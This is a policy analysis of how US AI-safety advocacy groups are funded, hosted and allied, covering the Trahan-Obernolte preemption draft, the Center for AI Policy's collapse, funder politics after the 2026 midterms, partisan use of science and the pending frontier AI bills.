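In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which forced safety groups to choose between a safety law and their allies. The bill would have made a version of the strongest state rules on frontier AI federal law and given more money and authority to the Commerce Department center that tests AI models. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action.

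Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) started campaigning before the draft came out, because Trahan had already said she was working on preemption. MacKenzie's *Voters Warn Trahan* describes a petition with more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. ARI's partners in the petition included the progressive groups Demand Progress, Public Citizen and a local chapter of Indivisible. ARI then bought advertisements in Trahan's district about the risks to children and civil rights, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*.

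In *The Flood*, an essay on political spending by AI safety donors, Anton Leicht thinks this was a mistake that followed from two earlier bets by the safety groups. He says they expected better deals later, as the public grew more worried and states passed more laws. He says they had also joined a very broad alliance to defeat the 2025 ban on state laws, and most of its members, such as unions and child safety groups, would never trade state laws for rules on catastrophic risk. Leicht adds that ARI's ads ignored what the draft would do for safety, and that one ended with a vigil for dead children.

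Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' AI commission rejected it on the day of its release, and that Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, said he would look to a committee chairman for AI legislation instead of Obernolte. So ARI probably didn't stop a safety law from passing. Leicht worries instead that other politicians may have learned that they will face attack ads if they offer safety groups an unusual trade. It's too early to know, but the campaign did not drive Trahan away from the subject. Her *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), published after the midterms, argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to act.

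Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn the floor that state laws provide into a "federal ceiling" while the technology was still changing quickly, according to ArcaMax. ARI also pointed out in a statement that states had acted for two decades while Congress stalled. More than 200 state lawmakers of both parties, from 42 states, made a similar case in a letter, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. Someone who cared only about catastrophic risk could accept Carson's argument, because a state might be first to respond to a danger that nobody had foreseen when Congress wrote the law.

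Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI also opposed preemption, but he praised the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. That suggests opposing the draft was not itself a sign of capture. ARI's advertising is a better sign. ARI was founded partly to reduce emerging risks, but when there was a bill on that subject, it talked to voters about other things. ARI could answer that ads have to use whatever moves voters, which is often true.

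ARI's record on an earlier bill is harder to interpret. In April, Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office listed ARI, Steinhauser's group and the Alliance for a Better Future as supporters of her bill to turn the White House's AI framework into law. So ARI doesn't oppose every national framework. But it backed the bill that social conservatives supported and fought the one that unions opposed, as Leicht's theory would predict. The two bills also had different terms, which may fully explain ARI's positions.

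A safety group's allies may not return its loyalty. Four days after the draft came out, Axios reported that the White House was negotiating to override some state AI laws in exchange for supporting bills on children's online safety and deepfakes, with Blackburn leading the talks. Such a trade could separate the Alliance for a Better Future from groups worried about severe risk. A safety group can guard against this by asking its allies early which offers they would accept without it. It should worry if none of its own staff can say what they would accept in return for preemption, or if they reject a bill before reading it.

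### Funders and companies

For months, Public First Action's only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which gave it $20 million. This raises the worry that a group set up to push for regulation of AI companies depends on one of them. Anthropic also favors the group's main policies, which could mean that it shaped the group's agenda or simply that it gave to people who already agreed with it.

Critics say Anthropic supports regulation because it wants rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't, which they call regulatory capture. Deborah Raji's objection to licensing was a version of this argument from the left. Sacks made it from the right in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get the regulation it wanted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had backed a California law that exempts smaller developers, so the burden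 falls on Anthropic and its largest competitors.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups, at least through that law. It does less to show that the groups Anthropic funds are independent, because a company can easily support a rule it already follows. The best evidence of independence would be a public dispute in which Public First Action backed a serious restriction that Anthropic opposed.

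The terms of the gift offer some protection. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Anthropic barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. But if Anthropic pays for staff and polling, other donors' gifts can go to the super PACs. Transformer calculated that the parent group had sent its super PACs at least $5.5 million by the spring, all from donors it would not name. The group's opponent, Leading the Future, discloses its own donors, though it also funds a nonprofit that doesn't. Transformer found the contrast awkward for a group whose top issue is transparency.

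A voter following the midterms could reasonably have seen one set of AI companies fighting another. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, described the election spending as reflecting the industry's own divisions. That perception hurts a safety group even if its donors never ask for anything, because a Republican aide can dismiss its advice as a competitor's lobbying.

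Philanthropic money raises a similar problem across the whole field. In November 2025, Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion on turning the public against AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced the figure to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and argued that a few donors, above all Open Philanthropy, supplied much of the money. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks and that it supports nonpartisan work. That is fair, and public concern about AI goes well beyond what these donors funded. Still, if one funder supports most of the groups in a field, those groups may avoid the same subjects without being told to.

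Steven Teles found that the first conservative public-interest law firms, founded in the 1970s, were tied to business donors whose interests conflicted with the firms' cause. The firms were supposed to defend free markets in court, but businesses often benefit from regulation that keeps competitors out, and they have to keep dealing with the agencies they might sue. Later firms, such as the Institute for Justice, kept more distance from business and chose clients whose cases made the principle easier to see. AI risk groups could face a similar conflict, because AI companies and their employees are among the few donors who already care about severe risk.

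Donors can also fight over the host. In March 2012 Charles and David Koch, who had helped fund Cato from the beginning, sued the institute, its president and the widow of its former chairman in a dispute over control. In *Cato Chairman Bob Levy's Response to David Koch's March 22 Statement*, Levy rejected Charles Koch's assurance that this was not a takeover. A small AI project has no say in such a fight, and may not know beforehand which donors have a legal claim on the institution that hosts it.

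Signs of funder capture can be easier to check than the others. An outsider can look for a bill on which the group disagreed with its largest donor, and check what share of the budget that donor provides. It's a bad sign if the group criticizes every leading AI company except the one that pays it. Secrecy about donors doesn't prove capture, but it stops people from checking, which is also why Humans First can't fully answer its critics.

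### How exposed each form is

The ratings below are rough judgments from a handful of cases, and a well-run organization could do better than the ratings for its form.

| Form | Host | Party | Allies | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted project | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Spin-out | Low once it has left | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| One-sided organization | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
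| Bipartisan organization | Low | Low | High | High |

A hosted project is the most vulnerable to pressure from a party, because politicians can both stop listening to the analyst and punish the host, whose managers also have taxes and immigration to think about. How vulnerable it is depends on the host. Heritage had enough money and standing to let its fellows question an executive order, while the America First Policy Institute had described its own AI agenda as aligned with the administration's. A one-sided group can refuse to follow the president, as the Alliance for a Better Future did in March 2026, but it still needs the party's politicians, which probably explains the Alliance's ad for Senator Marshall. A bipartisan group can lose one party's favor and keep working with the other, as long as that other party holds some power.

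Allies have more influence over a bipartisan organization than over the other two kinds because it has no political camp of its own. It gets its strength from coalitions, and the broader the coalition, the fewer positive proposals its members will accept. This rating is based mostly on ARI, but Steinhauser's group shows that a bipartisan organization can join a coalition and still talk about its own subject. A hosted project can rely on its host's reputation, so it needs fewer outside partners. The host's allies can still influence it through the host's management, for example if a union objected to something an analyst wrote at a progressive think tank.

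New independent groups, whether one-sided or bipartisan, often begin with one or two large donors, so they are the most exposed to funders. A host usually has many donors, and perhaps none of them cares much about a small AI program. This protects the program only if AI companies aren't among the larger donors. R Street has spread its income more widely since leaving Heartland, but about half of it comes from corporations.

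Some kinds of capture are also easier to escape than others. Lehrer, Taylor and the Heritage lawyers all left their hosts and kept working elsewhere, with their views and most of their reputations intact. Staff rarely quit over allies or donors, partly because they usually agree with them and partly because the next employer in such a small field may well have the same ones.

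## Funding, survival and the risk of being ignored

Donors can end an organization without capturing it, just by no longer giving. The field has few donors and they talk to each other, so several may stop in the same year. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) closed this way in 2025, two years after it started. It is the main failure so far among groups working on severe AI risk.

### The Center for AI Policy

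The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) launched in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Its launch announcement described its aim as building a "stop button for AI" in the US government. A new federal authority would license advanced systems, monitor the hardware they run on and have emergency powers to shut down development. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), so it could lobby for this openly.

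In a May 2025 fundraising appeal, CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, counted 406 meetings with congressional staff. Three offices had accepted CAIP's changes to their draft AI bills, but none of those bills passed. In 2024 CAIP was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a small bill to help sellers of synthetic DNA check who their customers are.

CAIP worked with both parties. One member of its government relations team had been legislative director for Representative John Mica, a Florida Republican, and another had advised Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. It published its first full model bill in April 2024. A year later it rewrote the bill for a Republican Congress, giving more of the work to private auditors and less to a federal agency. But it was led by Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had been an effective altruist for 15 years, rather than by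 a prominent Republican and a prominent Democrat.

In 2024 several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe hired as fast as he could find people. By May 2025 CAIP was spending $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 left. It had unsuccessfully asked eight funders and individuals for money, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. According to Green-Lowe, none of them offered a specific criticism; they preferred other projects, no longer believed politics could make AI safer, or had heard from someone else that CAIP was a poor investment. The money was due to run out at the end of May, a month before the Senate voted on state AI laws.

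Congress seems to have given CAIP a reasonable hearing for a group of its size, even as donors seem to have stopped listening. Green-Lowe concedes that almost any group can get a meeting or two with a junior aide, because refusing would give offense. His better evidence is that legislative directors and committee lawyers met CAIP repeatedly and asked for its advice, though he was asking for money at the time and couldn't name the offices that had accepted CAIP's edits without breaking their confidence.

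### Why it closed

There seem to have been several reasons. A former CAIP researcher thought the group's own worst mistake was probably hiring too quickly, which put people in jobs that didn't suit them and left the team short of technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder who was well connected in AI safety, left in the spring of 2024, and Green-Lowe came to believe that donors had read far too much into his departure.

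None of these accounts mentions a quarrel between the Republicans and Democrats on the staff, so we can learn less from them about bipartisan organizations than about independent ones. Green-Lowe managed the team, wrote model legislation and drafted every funding application until CAIP got a director of development in October 2024. A think tank would have given him a finance office and experienced managers.

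The former researcher also blamed funders for setting the bar for advocacy too high and for favoring research, which their staff understood better than advocacy. The funders worried that a clumsy group could turn AI safety into a partisan cause, help to pass a bad law, or use up the little time that aides have for the subject. The researcher guessed that 2 or 3 percent of AI safety money went to direct advocacy, but thought it could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent. CAIP courted both parties partly to avoid making the issue partisan, but that evidently did not reassure the funders enough.

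Refusals by major funders can also discourage other donors. At least one reader of the appeal reasoned that if every major funder had declined, those funders probably knew something that outsiders didn't. That is a sensible inference for a small donor, but it means that a few private judgments can close a group without anyone having to defend them in public.

The best evidence that bipartisanship did not doom CAIP is that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which started in the same year with the same tax status, has survived. But ARI had a former congressman as a founder and also worked on present harms, while CAIP asked for mandatory safety rules from the start. Green-Lowe himself thought ARI was better placed to advance moderate bills. Donors may have been choosing between those strategies or between the people running the groups.

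One of CAIP's problems did come from its form. Congressional offices asked which part of the public it represented, and it lost credibility when it had no good answer. CAIP hired organizers and built a network of student groups at 25 colleges, largely so that it could answer this question. An analyst at a union or at Heritage rarely gets this question, because congressional aides already know whom the organization represents.

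### The dispute over conservative grants

People also argued about whether Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, would pay for work on the right. Most of the grants it recommended needed approval from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several causes that made up less than 5 percent of its giving.

Later that year Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, claimed that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any policy work even slightly right of center. He thought this was because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with the right. He argued that groups that depended on this money would therefore avoid Republicans, which would make AI policy more partisan. Habryka warned that he was partly speculating. He also had a grievance, since Open Philanthropy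 had cut much of its support for his organization.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, replied around the end of 2024, after Republicans had won the White House and both chambers of Congress. He confirmed that Good Ventures had indicated it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy, but said the boundary was fuzzy and far narrower than Habryka had described. He added that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended conservative projects to other donors. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available, but that his team had searched for years and found few proposals that it thought would do much to reduce the risk.

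Habryka answered that the team rarely met the people who could do this work, partly because of its own earlier choices. It is hard to tell from outside who is right, because both men's explanations predict the same result. If conservatives expect a refusal, few will apply, and a funder who is sincerely looking will see few good proposals.

On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would now consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case, and that it hoped to define the limits more clearly over time. It did not think this was a large change, since it was already sending such projects to other donors.

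By 2026 there was clearly more money for conservative work on AI, as the budgets of the Alliance for a Better Future and of Public First Action's Republican project show, though little of it has a public link to Good Ventures. Leicht, who knows many prospective donors at AI companies, says that some of them are Republicans. A conservative founder probably has a better chance of finding money now than in 2024, but would still have to decide whether to take it from Good Ventures, given that critics made an issue of Humans First's much more distant connection to Moskovitz.

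### What $3 million buys

Suppose a funder has $3 million to spend over three years, either on a hosted project or on a new organization. The comparison below is an illustration, but CAIP's accounts provide some real costs. Green-Lowe put CAIP's minimum budget at $1.6 million a year for ten people, or $160,000 each, including health insurance, events and office space. He considered the salaries well below market rates, and when CAIP tried offering less, it attracted candidates with obvious problems.

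The other figures are assumptions:

- The host keeps 15 percent, the top of the usual range for comprehensive fiscal sponsorship in Northeastern University's guide. A large think tank might charge more.
- The new organization needs two full-time people to raise money and run the office, while the hosted project needs half of one person's time.
- The host takes two months to hire an analyst, who writes a first paper in three months, the length of GovAI's Washington fellowship.
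- The new organization takes ten months, as CAIP did between its launch and its first full model bill.

| | Hosted project | New organization |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Host's fee | $450,000 | None |
| Staff-years the rest pays for | 15.9 | 18.8 |
| Staff-years spent running things | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Staff-years left for policy work | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Months before the first major publication | 5 | 10 |

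The hosted project has an advantage of less than two staff-years, too small to settle the choice between them. The new organization would have the advantage if it needed fewer than about one and a half people for administration. A funder who chooses a host mainly to save money is probably making a mistake, or at least has a weak reason.

The difference in time matters more. CAIP needed 19 months to reach its full staff of ten. A group that started in January 2027 and moved at that speed would publish its first bill that November and be fully staffed in August 2028, three months before the presidential election. Founders with money and allies can move faster. The Alliance for a Better Future went from a planning meeting to a public launch in under seven months, but the institutions behind it lent it staff.

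Getting tax-exempt status can add further delay. In 2025, delays at the Internal Revenue Service were holding up a donor's promised gift to a charity that CAIP was setting up alongside its lobbying group. A founder can avoid the wait by starting under a fiscal sponsor, but then has to pay the sponsor's fee. Hosted projects use the host's tax status from the first day.

When the grant runs out, a host can move a good analyst to another program or pay the salary from general funds, although it may also decide that AI is no longer a priority. A new organization has to find another $1 million a year or close. Keeping six months of spending in reserve would take $500,000 of the original grant, or about three staff-years. The reserve seems worth the money, since CAIP had little more than one month's spending left when it asked the public for help.

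### What the midterms changed

Even a group with secure funding can see the politicians it knows lose power. Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026) describes the party's best general election result in decades. Democrats also took the Senate, and Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, cites a count of at least seven Republican seats that changed hands. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thought on the morning after the vote that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats.

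If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and 258 House seats, they will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that President Trump would still have his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives. These numbers are small enough that a conservative group could matter a great deal by persuading a dozen senators, even if the rest of the party ignored it.

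For a project at a conservative think tank, the result threatens influence more than survival. The host has other donors and works on other subjects, so it can keep going until its party returns to power. Republicans lose their committee chairs in January, but an AI analyst there can still talk to the White House. The risk is that the analyst spends two years writing papers for a minority that mainly wants to oppose whatever Democrats propose.

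An independent conservative group has less to fall back on. All four of the Alliance for a Better Future's Senate candidates lost, and it has no tax or energy program to keep its donors interested. But it has a clear job, since the senators whose votes Democrats need will want a conservative reason for supporting an AI bill. One-sided groups on the left, by contrast, gain access but also have to show results to supporters who now expect laws.

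A bipartisan organization's main advantage after any election is that it still has contacts in both parties, but it may lose influence if the winners think they no longer need to compromise. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026) urges the new majority to act boldly and warns that the technology industry will try to win Democrats back with money and access. If a group funded by people at AI companies recommends a deal with Republicans that same month, it could easily look like part of that effort.

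More access to Democrats also doesn't guarantee more attention to severe risk. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the planned bills cover both AI systems and data centers. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but he says the election's most obvious effect is on data centers, as voters passed more than 30 measures to restrict their construction. He also doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. Safety groups could find in 2027 that a friendly majority mostly wants to discuss electricity bills, much as groups on the right have found that conservatives want to discuss children.

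### Many groups or a few

Since nobody knows who will hold power in two years, a funder might want to support several groups. Leicht makes the fullest case for this. He expects employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich when their firms go public, and many to spend some of the money on AI policy. Only a handful of advocacy organizations could absorb that money. He wants funders to build "a roster of uncorrelated bets", meaning groups with different politics, messages and backers, so that one mistake would not ruin them all.

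Leicht argues that an unconventional Republican candidate might hear out a donor who worries about AI safety, but not one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might like the warning about catastrophe but refuse to deal with anyone connected to an AI company. If a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, he argues, every senator has to be able to explain it to their own voters, and no single organization can write all of those explanations.

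He also thinks that concentrated funding attracts opposition. When one visible cluster of groups represents AI safety, opponents know whom to attack and can do it easily. His example is the Manhattan primary that Alex Bores lost, where each side's spending drew in the other's and the race became a fight about AI money. He says some politicians concluded that it was safer not to talk about AI at all. If safety money went to many camps, no party would gain much by attacking it.

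The general election gives this some support. White found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The industry's network, Leading the Future, put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Stan reports that the Democrat who beat her had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". A few days before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described AI super PACs changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

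But most of the losers were Republicans in a Democratic wave, and many would have lost even without AI donors' support. White's figures also include crypto money. They are better evidence that money can't save a candidate in a bad year than that concentrated money causes a backlash. They fit better with Leicht's other claim, that political money is most useful early, when it helps politicians find a position on AI that suits them, and much less useful once it is spent on a close election.

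Leicht takes the opposing case seriously. On this view, Democrats are likely to lead on technology regulation, and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. Donors should therefore join the one coalition that can win and fund it well enough to do so, because several small groups with different demands would only give undecided politicians an excuse to wait. Congressional offices often asked CAIP what other groups thought of its proposals, so they would probably notice public disagreement among safety groups. Leicht accepts this drawback because nobody yet knows which safety policy is best, and he would rather see the groups argue than unite behind a weak idea.

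Fixed costs are another reason to fund fewer organizations. If the funder in the example split $3 million among three new organizations, each could afford about two people, who would spend much of their time on fundraising and bookkeeping. CAIP had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Green-Lowe says congressional offices noticed when it lacked an organizer or a policy expert. An independent lobbying group probably needs at least six or seven people to be worth starting, which at CAIP's costs means about $1 million a year.

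Hosted projects make variety cheaper because a host can use a single analyst. The same $3 million, after fees, would pay for two or three people for three years at each of two think tanks, one conservative and one progressive. A funder with less than $1 million a year could therefore reach both parties through hosts, but not by founding two organizations. The drawback is the loss of control that comes with any host, and if both think tanks have donors in the AI industry, funding both might not spread the risk much.

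The same is true of donors. CAIP's eight potential funders were formally separate, but some were hearing the same opinions about it, and all declined in the same period. Open Philanthropy warned in 2024 that relying so heavily on Good Ventures was a structural risk. Ten organizations that differ in party, staff and message could still fail together if they all apply to the same few donors. Leicht suggests that future donors commit money publicly before they have it, so that founders with unusual politics can start building organizations now. He adds that a group needs time in Washington, and senior staff with good reputations, before it can spend much money well.

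## Differences between the right and the left

Think tanks may not do the same job in both parties, though a funder who pays for one analyst at a conservative think tank and another at a progressive one is assuming that they do. *Ideological Republicans and Group Interest Democrats* (2015), by the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, describes the Republican Party as the agent of an ideological movement whose supporters prize doctrinal purity, and the Democratic Party as a coalition of social groups that want concrete action from government. In a summary of their 2016 book for Good Authority, they add that this has held for decades. Republicans think the parties are fighting over two ideologies, Democrats think they are fighting over which groups government will help, and Grossmann and Hopkins say each is basically right about their own side.

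If this is right, the two parties take up new subjects differently. On the right, somebody has to explain what conservatism implies about the subject, as Right on Crime's Statement of Principles did for prisons. Think tanks and movement groups routinely do this, so they are the natural hosts for a conservative project. On the left, an aide is more likely to ask which groups support a bill, and to defer to unions about work and to civil rights organizations about discrimination. A union, a civil rights body or a consumer group may therefore be the natural host for a Democratic project.

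Severe AI risk fits awkwardly into the second arrangement, because no large Democratic group has members who joined it to prevent loss of control. A union could treat the subject as a jobs and workplace safety issue, and a consumer group as a product safety issue, but either would be stretching its mission. Gifts to unions, which fall under section 501(c)(5), also aren't deductible as charity, so a donor who wants the deduction would have to fund a related charity instead.

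Seth Masket's *What Political Parties Talk About When They Talk About Groups* raises the main objection to the thesis, which is that Democrats may be speaking ideologically when they mention groups, and Republicans may be speaking about groups when they mention ideology. AI politics gives this some support. The Alliance for a Better Future has a council of social-conservative organizations, which looks a lot like a coalition of groups, while Bernie Sanders's attacks on AI billionaires are ideological. Masket still thinks the parties differ in ways that circumstances can't explain. The thesis also predates Trump's presidency. His White House can stop a Republican bill in Utah, so the party is following a leader as much as a doctrine.

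So the thesis is probably best treated as a tendency, but one part of it has held up well on AI. Grossmann and Hopkins argue that Americans tend to prefer smaller government in general, as conservatives do, but favor left-of-center positions on most specific policies. The conservatives in Engagious's focus groups reacted to AI rules in much the same way.

### Who cites scientists

The right and the left also differ in how often they cite research, which matters for groups led by technical experts. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examines citations to scientific papers in 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 ideological think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Left-leaning think tanks were more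 than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

Part of the committee gap seems to come from party control. When a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, it cited science an average of 196 more times in the next term. Every committee in Congress will pass from Republicans to Democrats in January.

The researchers also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in and around government, including congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and political journalists. The results fit the pattern:

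| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Completely or partially trust scientists to produce unbiased, accurate knowledge | 96.0% | 63.7% |
| Completely trust them to do so | 44.1% | 9.9% |
| Call the National Academies "very trustworthy" on public policy | 61.2% | 22.8% |

A nonpartisan group of AI researchers can therefore expect an easier hearing from Democratic staff. It can still get a hearing on the right, since nearly two-thirds of the Republicans trusted scientists at least partly, and trusted them more than Republican voters did. But a technical paper probably needs more help there from a conservative who can explain why it matters.

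These numbers have limits. A committee may cite a paper because it supports a decision members have already made. Scientists are mostly Democrats and may study more of the questions Democrats care about. The study also left out centrist and bipartisan think tanks, so it can't show whether a bipartisan host closes the gap.

Even when the parties work on the same question, they rarely use the same research. The study gives the example of two papers on the minimum wage, one from the left-leaning Urban Institute and one from the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute. They cite 62 scientific papers between them, and only one appears in both. The Urban Institute paper is mostly about who gains from a higher wage, while the Employment Policies Institute paper is almost entirely about lost jobs.

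In a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that only 6.7 percent of papers with at least two citations had been cited by both sides, compared with the 14.1 percent they would have expected if party made no difference. Computer science had an especially low rate, at 20 to 25 percent of what was expected for the field, while economics reached about half. Alexander Furnas told Northwestern University, in *Northwestern study finds bipartisan cited science is rarely used by policymakers*, that "the more political a topic, the more partisan the science seems to be". Shared technical evidence on AI may therefore become harder to find as the parties divide over it.

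Right-leaning think tank documents that cited papers used by both sides received 65 percent more citations from later policy documents than those that didn't. On the left, the difference was about 26 percent. The study can't show that the shared papers caused the extra citations, since better analysts may simply find better papers. Still, using the same evidence as its opponents doesn't seem to hurt a conservative think tank, which is somewhat encouraging for conservative hosts.

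### Progressive institutions and severe risk

Four progressive institutions illustrate how the Democratic coalition sees AI. The Center for American Progress, a large think tank that supplies Democratic administrations with plans and people, is the nearest equivalent to Heritage. In 2023 it urged President Biden to issue an executive order on AI. Most of its proposals were about fairness, competition and lost jobs, but it also asked the government to prepare for AI systems that might threaten public safety. An analyst working on severe risk could build on that last proposal.

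Unlike the think tank, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has millions of members. The AI principles it announced in October 2025 cover collective bargaining, surveillance and other harmful uses of AI at work, copyright, training and civil rights. None of them is about systems that escape human control, but one is that workers should have a voice in AI research and development, which might give a safety specialist a way to get involved.

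The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, is the most skeptical of the four. In its 2025 overview of the industry, it treated artificial general intelligence as a mythology that helps companies win public support and avoid scrutiny. AI Now has also warned about using general-purpose models in military and nuclear systems, so it takes some catastrophic harms seriously. It blames these harms on companies and governments that deploy unreliable software, while much of the safety field worries about software becoming too capable.

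Public Citizen, the consumer group Ralph Nader founded, called in 2023 for a pause on generative AI until the government had safeguards in place. The demand resembles those of the safety movement, but Public Citizen's reasons were mostly about democracy, consumers, inequality, workers and the environment.

All four would probably support many of the rules that safety groups want, but for different reasons, which becomes a problem when those reasons lead to different choices. The June draft from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), which lists unions and consumer advocates among the draft's opponents. Those groups cared more about keeping state laws than about getting the audits. A safety analyst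 employed by one of them would have had to oppose the draft or keep quiet.

Newer groups have started closer to the Democratic Party. Democratic organizers founded the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, with backing from technology workers. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the group wants strong AI safety rules and workers' rights, and opposes what it sees as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. This combination would be hard to find on the right. The group had nearly $400,000 at the end of June, compared with Leading the Future's $31 million, so it was more a sign of interest than a major influence on the midterms.

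The American Innovation Policy Forum, which alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations announced in July, may matter more for talent. It aims to define a center-left position on AI before 2028. It planned to hold listening sessions around the country, after which its fellows would present policy recommendations to lawmakers starting in the fall. It is the closest thing so far to an openly Democratic counterpart of the Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship, though it is too new for outsiders to count any placements. According to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026), another Democratic group began a similar effort in November to answer voters' worries about AI.

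Organizers and former officials, not unions or civil rights bodies, started the first two groups, which is weak evidence against Grossmann and Hopkins's account. This may also reflect the election calendar. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, describe a party that is turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for the next presidential race, so access to the party should be easy for a few years.

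### Voting Democratic and being trusted by Democrats

Critics on the right often say that AI safety already belongs to the left, and they have some evidence when it comes to personal politics. The field's largest donor, Dustin Moskovitz, gives mostly to Democrats, and at Americans for Responsible Innovation more staff have clear Democratic backgrounds than Republican ones. Many people conclude that safety groups need to hire only on the right, because Democrats will listen to them anyway.

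A former Biden official told Politico that "in DC, on the left they think EAs [effective altruists] are the devil". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* repeats the remark and cites a Brookings complaint that the main AI safety discussion favors abstract future scenarios over harms that marginalized people already suffer. Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian made a similar objection to Horizon's fellows in 2023. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*) that money pouring into the rival AI camps had polarized the field just when civil rights needed more attention.

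Some of this criticism comes from within the field. When a survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, being too insular was among the most common answers. Alex McCoy, then head of the left coalition at Humans First, argued that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with constituencies that have power of their own. His advice applies the coalition theory of the Democratic Party. A safety researcher who votes for Democrats adds one vote, but does not represent nurses, teachers or anyone else whose support a Democratic senator needs.

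Democrats can come to trust AI safety people, but they seem to do so one office at a time, after long acquaintance. In February 2026 Sanders visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was unusually direct in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), writing that he had "been hearing about the existential threat to humankind for years". He had spent four years learning from AI experts, companies and researchers, many of them in his state, and doubted that everyone else in Congress had done the same. The Horizon fellowship's placements also fit this pattern, since more of its fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices than to Democratic ones.

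Funders may therefore find a different shortage in each party. The right has respected organizations that can host projects, but few people who know the subject. The left probably has more people who know it, but they work mostly outside the institutions that Democrats consult.

### Who puts their name on the bills

Sponsorship gives a rough measure of how far concern about severe risk has spread in each party, because a member who leads a bill has to defend it to constituents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main frontier AI proposals as of December 4. House members also introduced two related bills on July 23, the original version of the FRONTIER Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026) and the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill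 to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

| Bill | Leading Democrats | Leading Republicans | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs | Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | None | Approval before a model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | None | Outside evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |
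| FRONTIER Act (July) | Trahan | Obernolte, Franklin | Audits and incident reports under uniform national standards |
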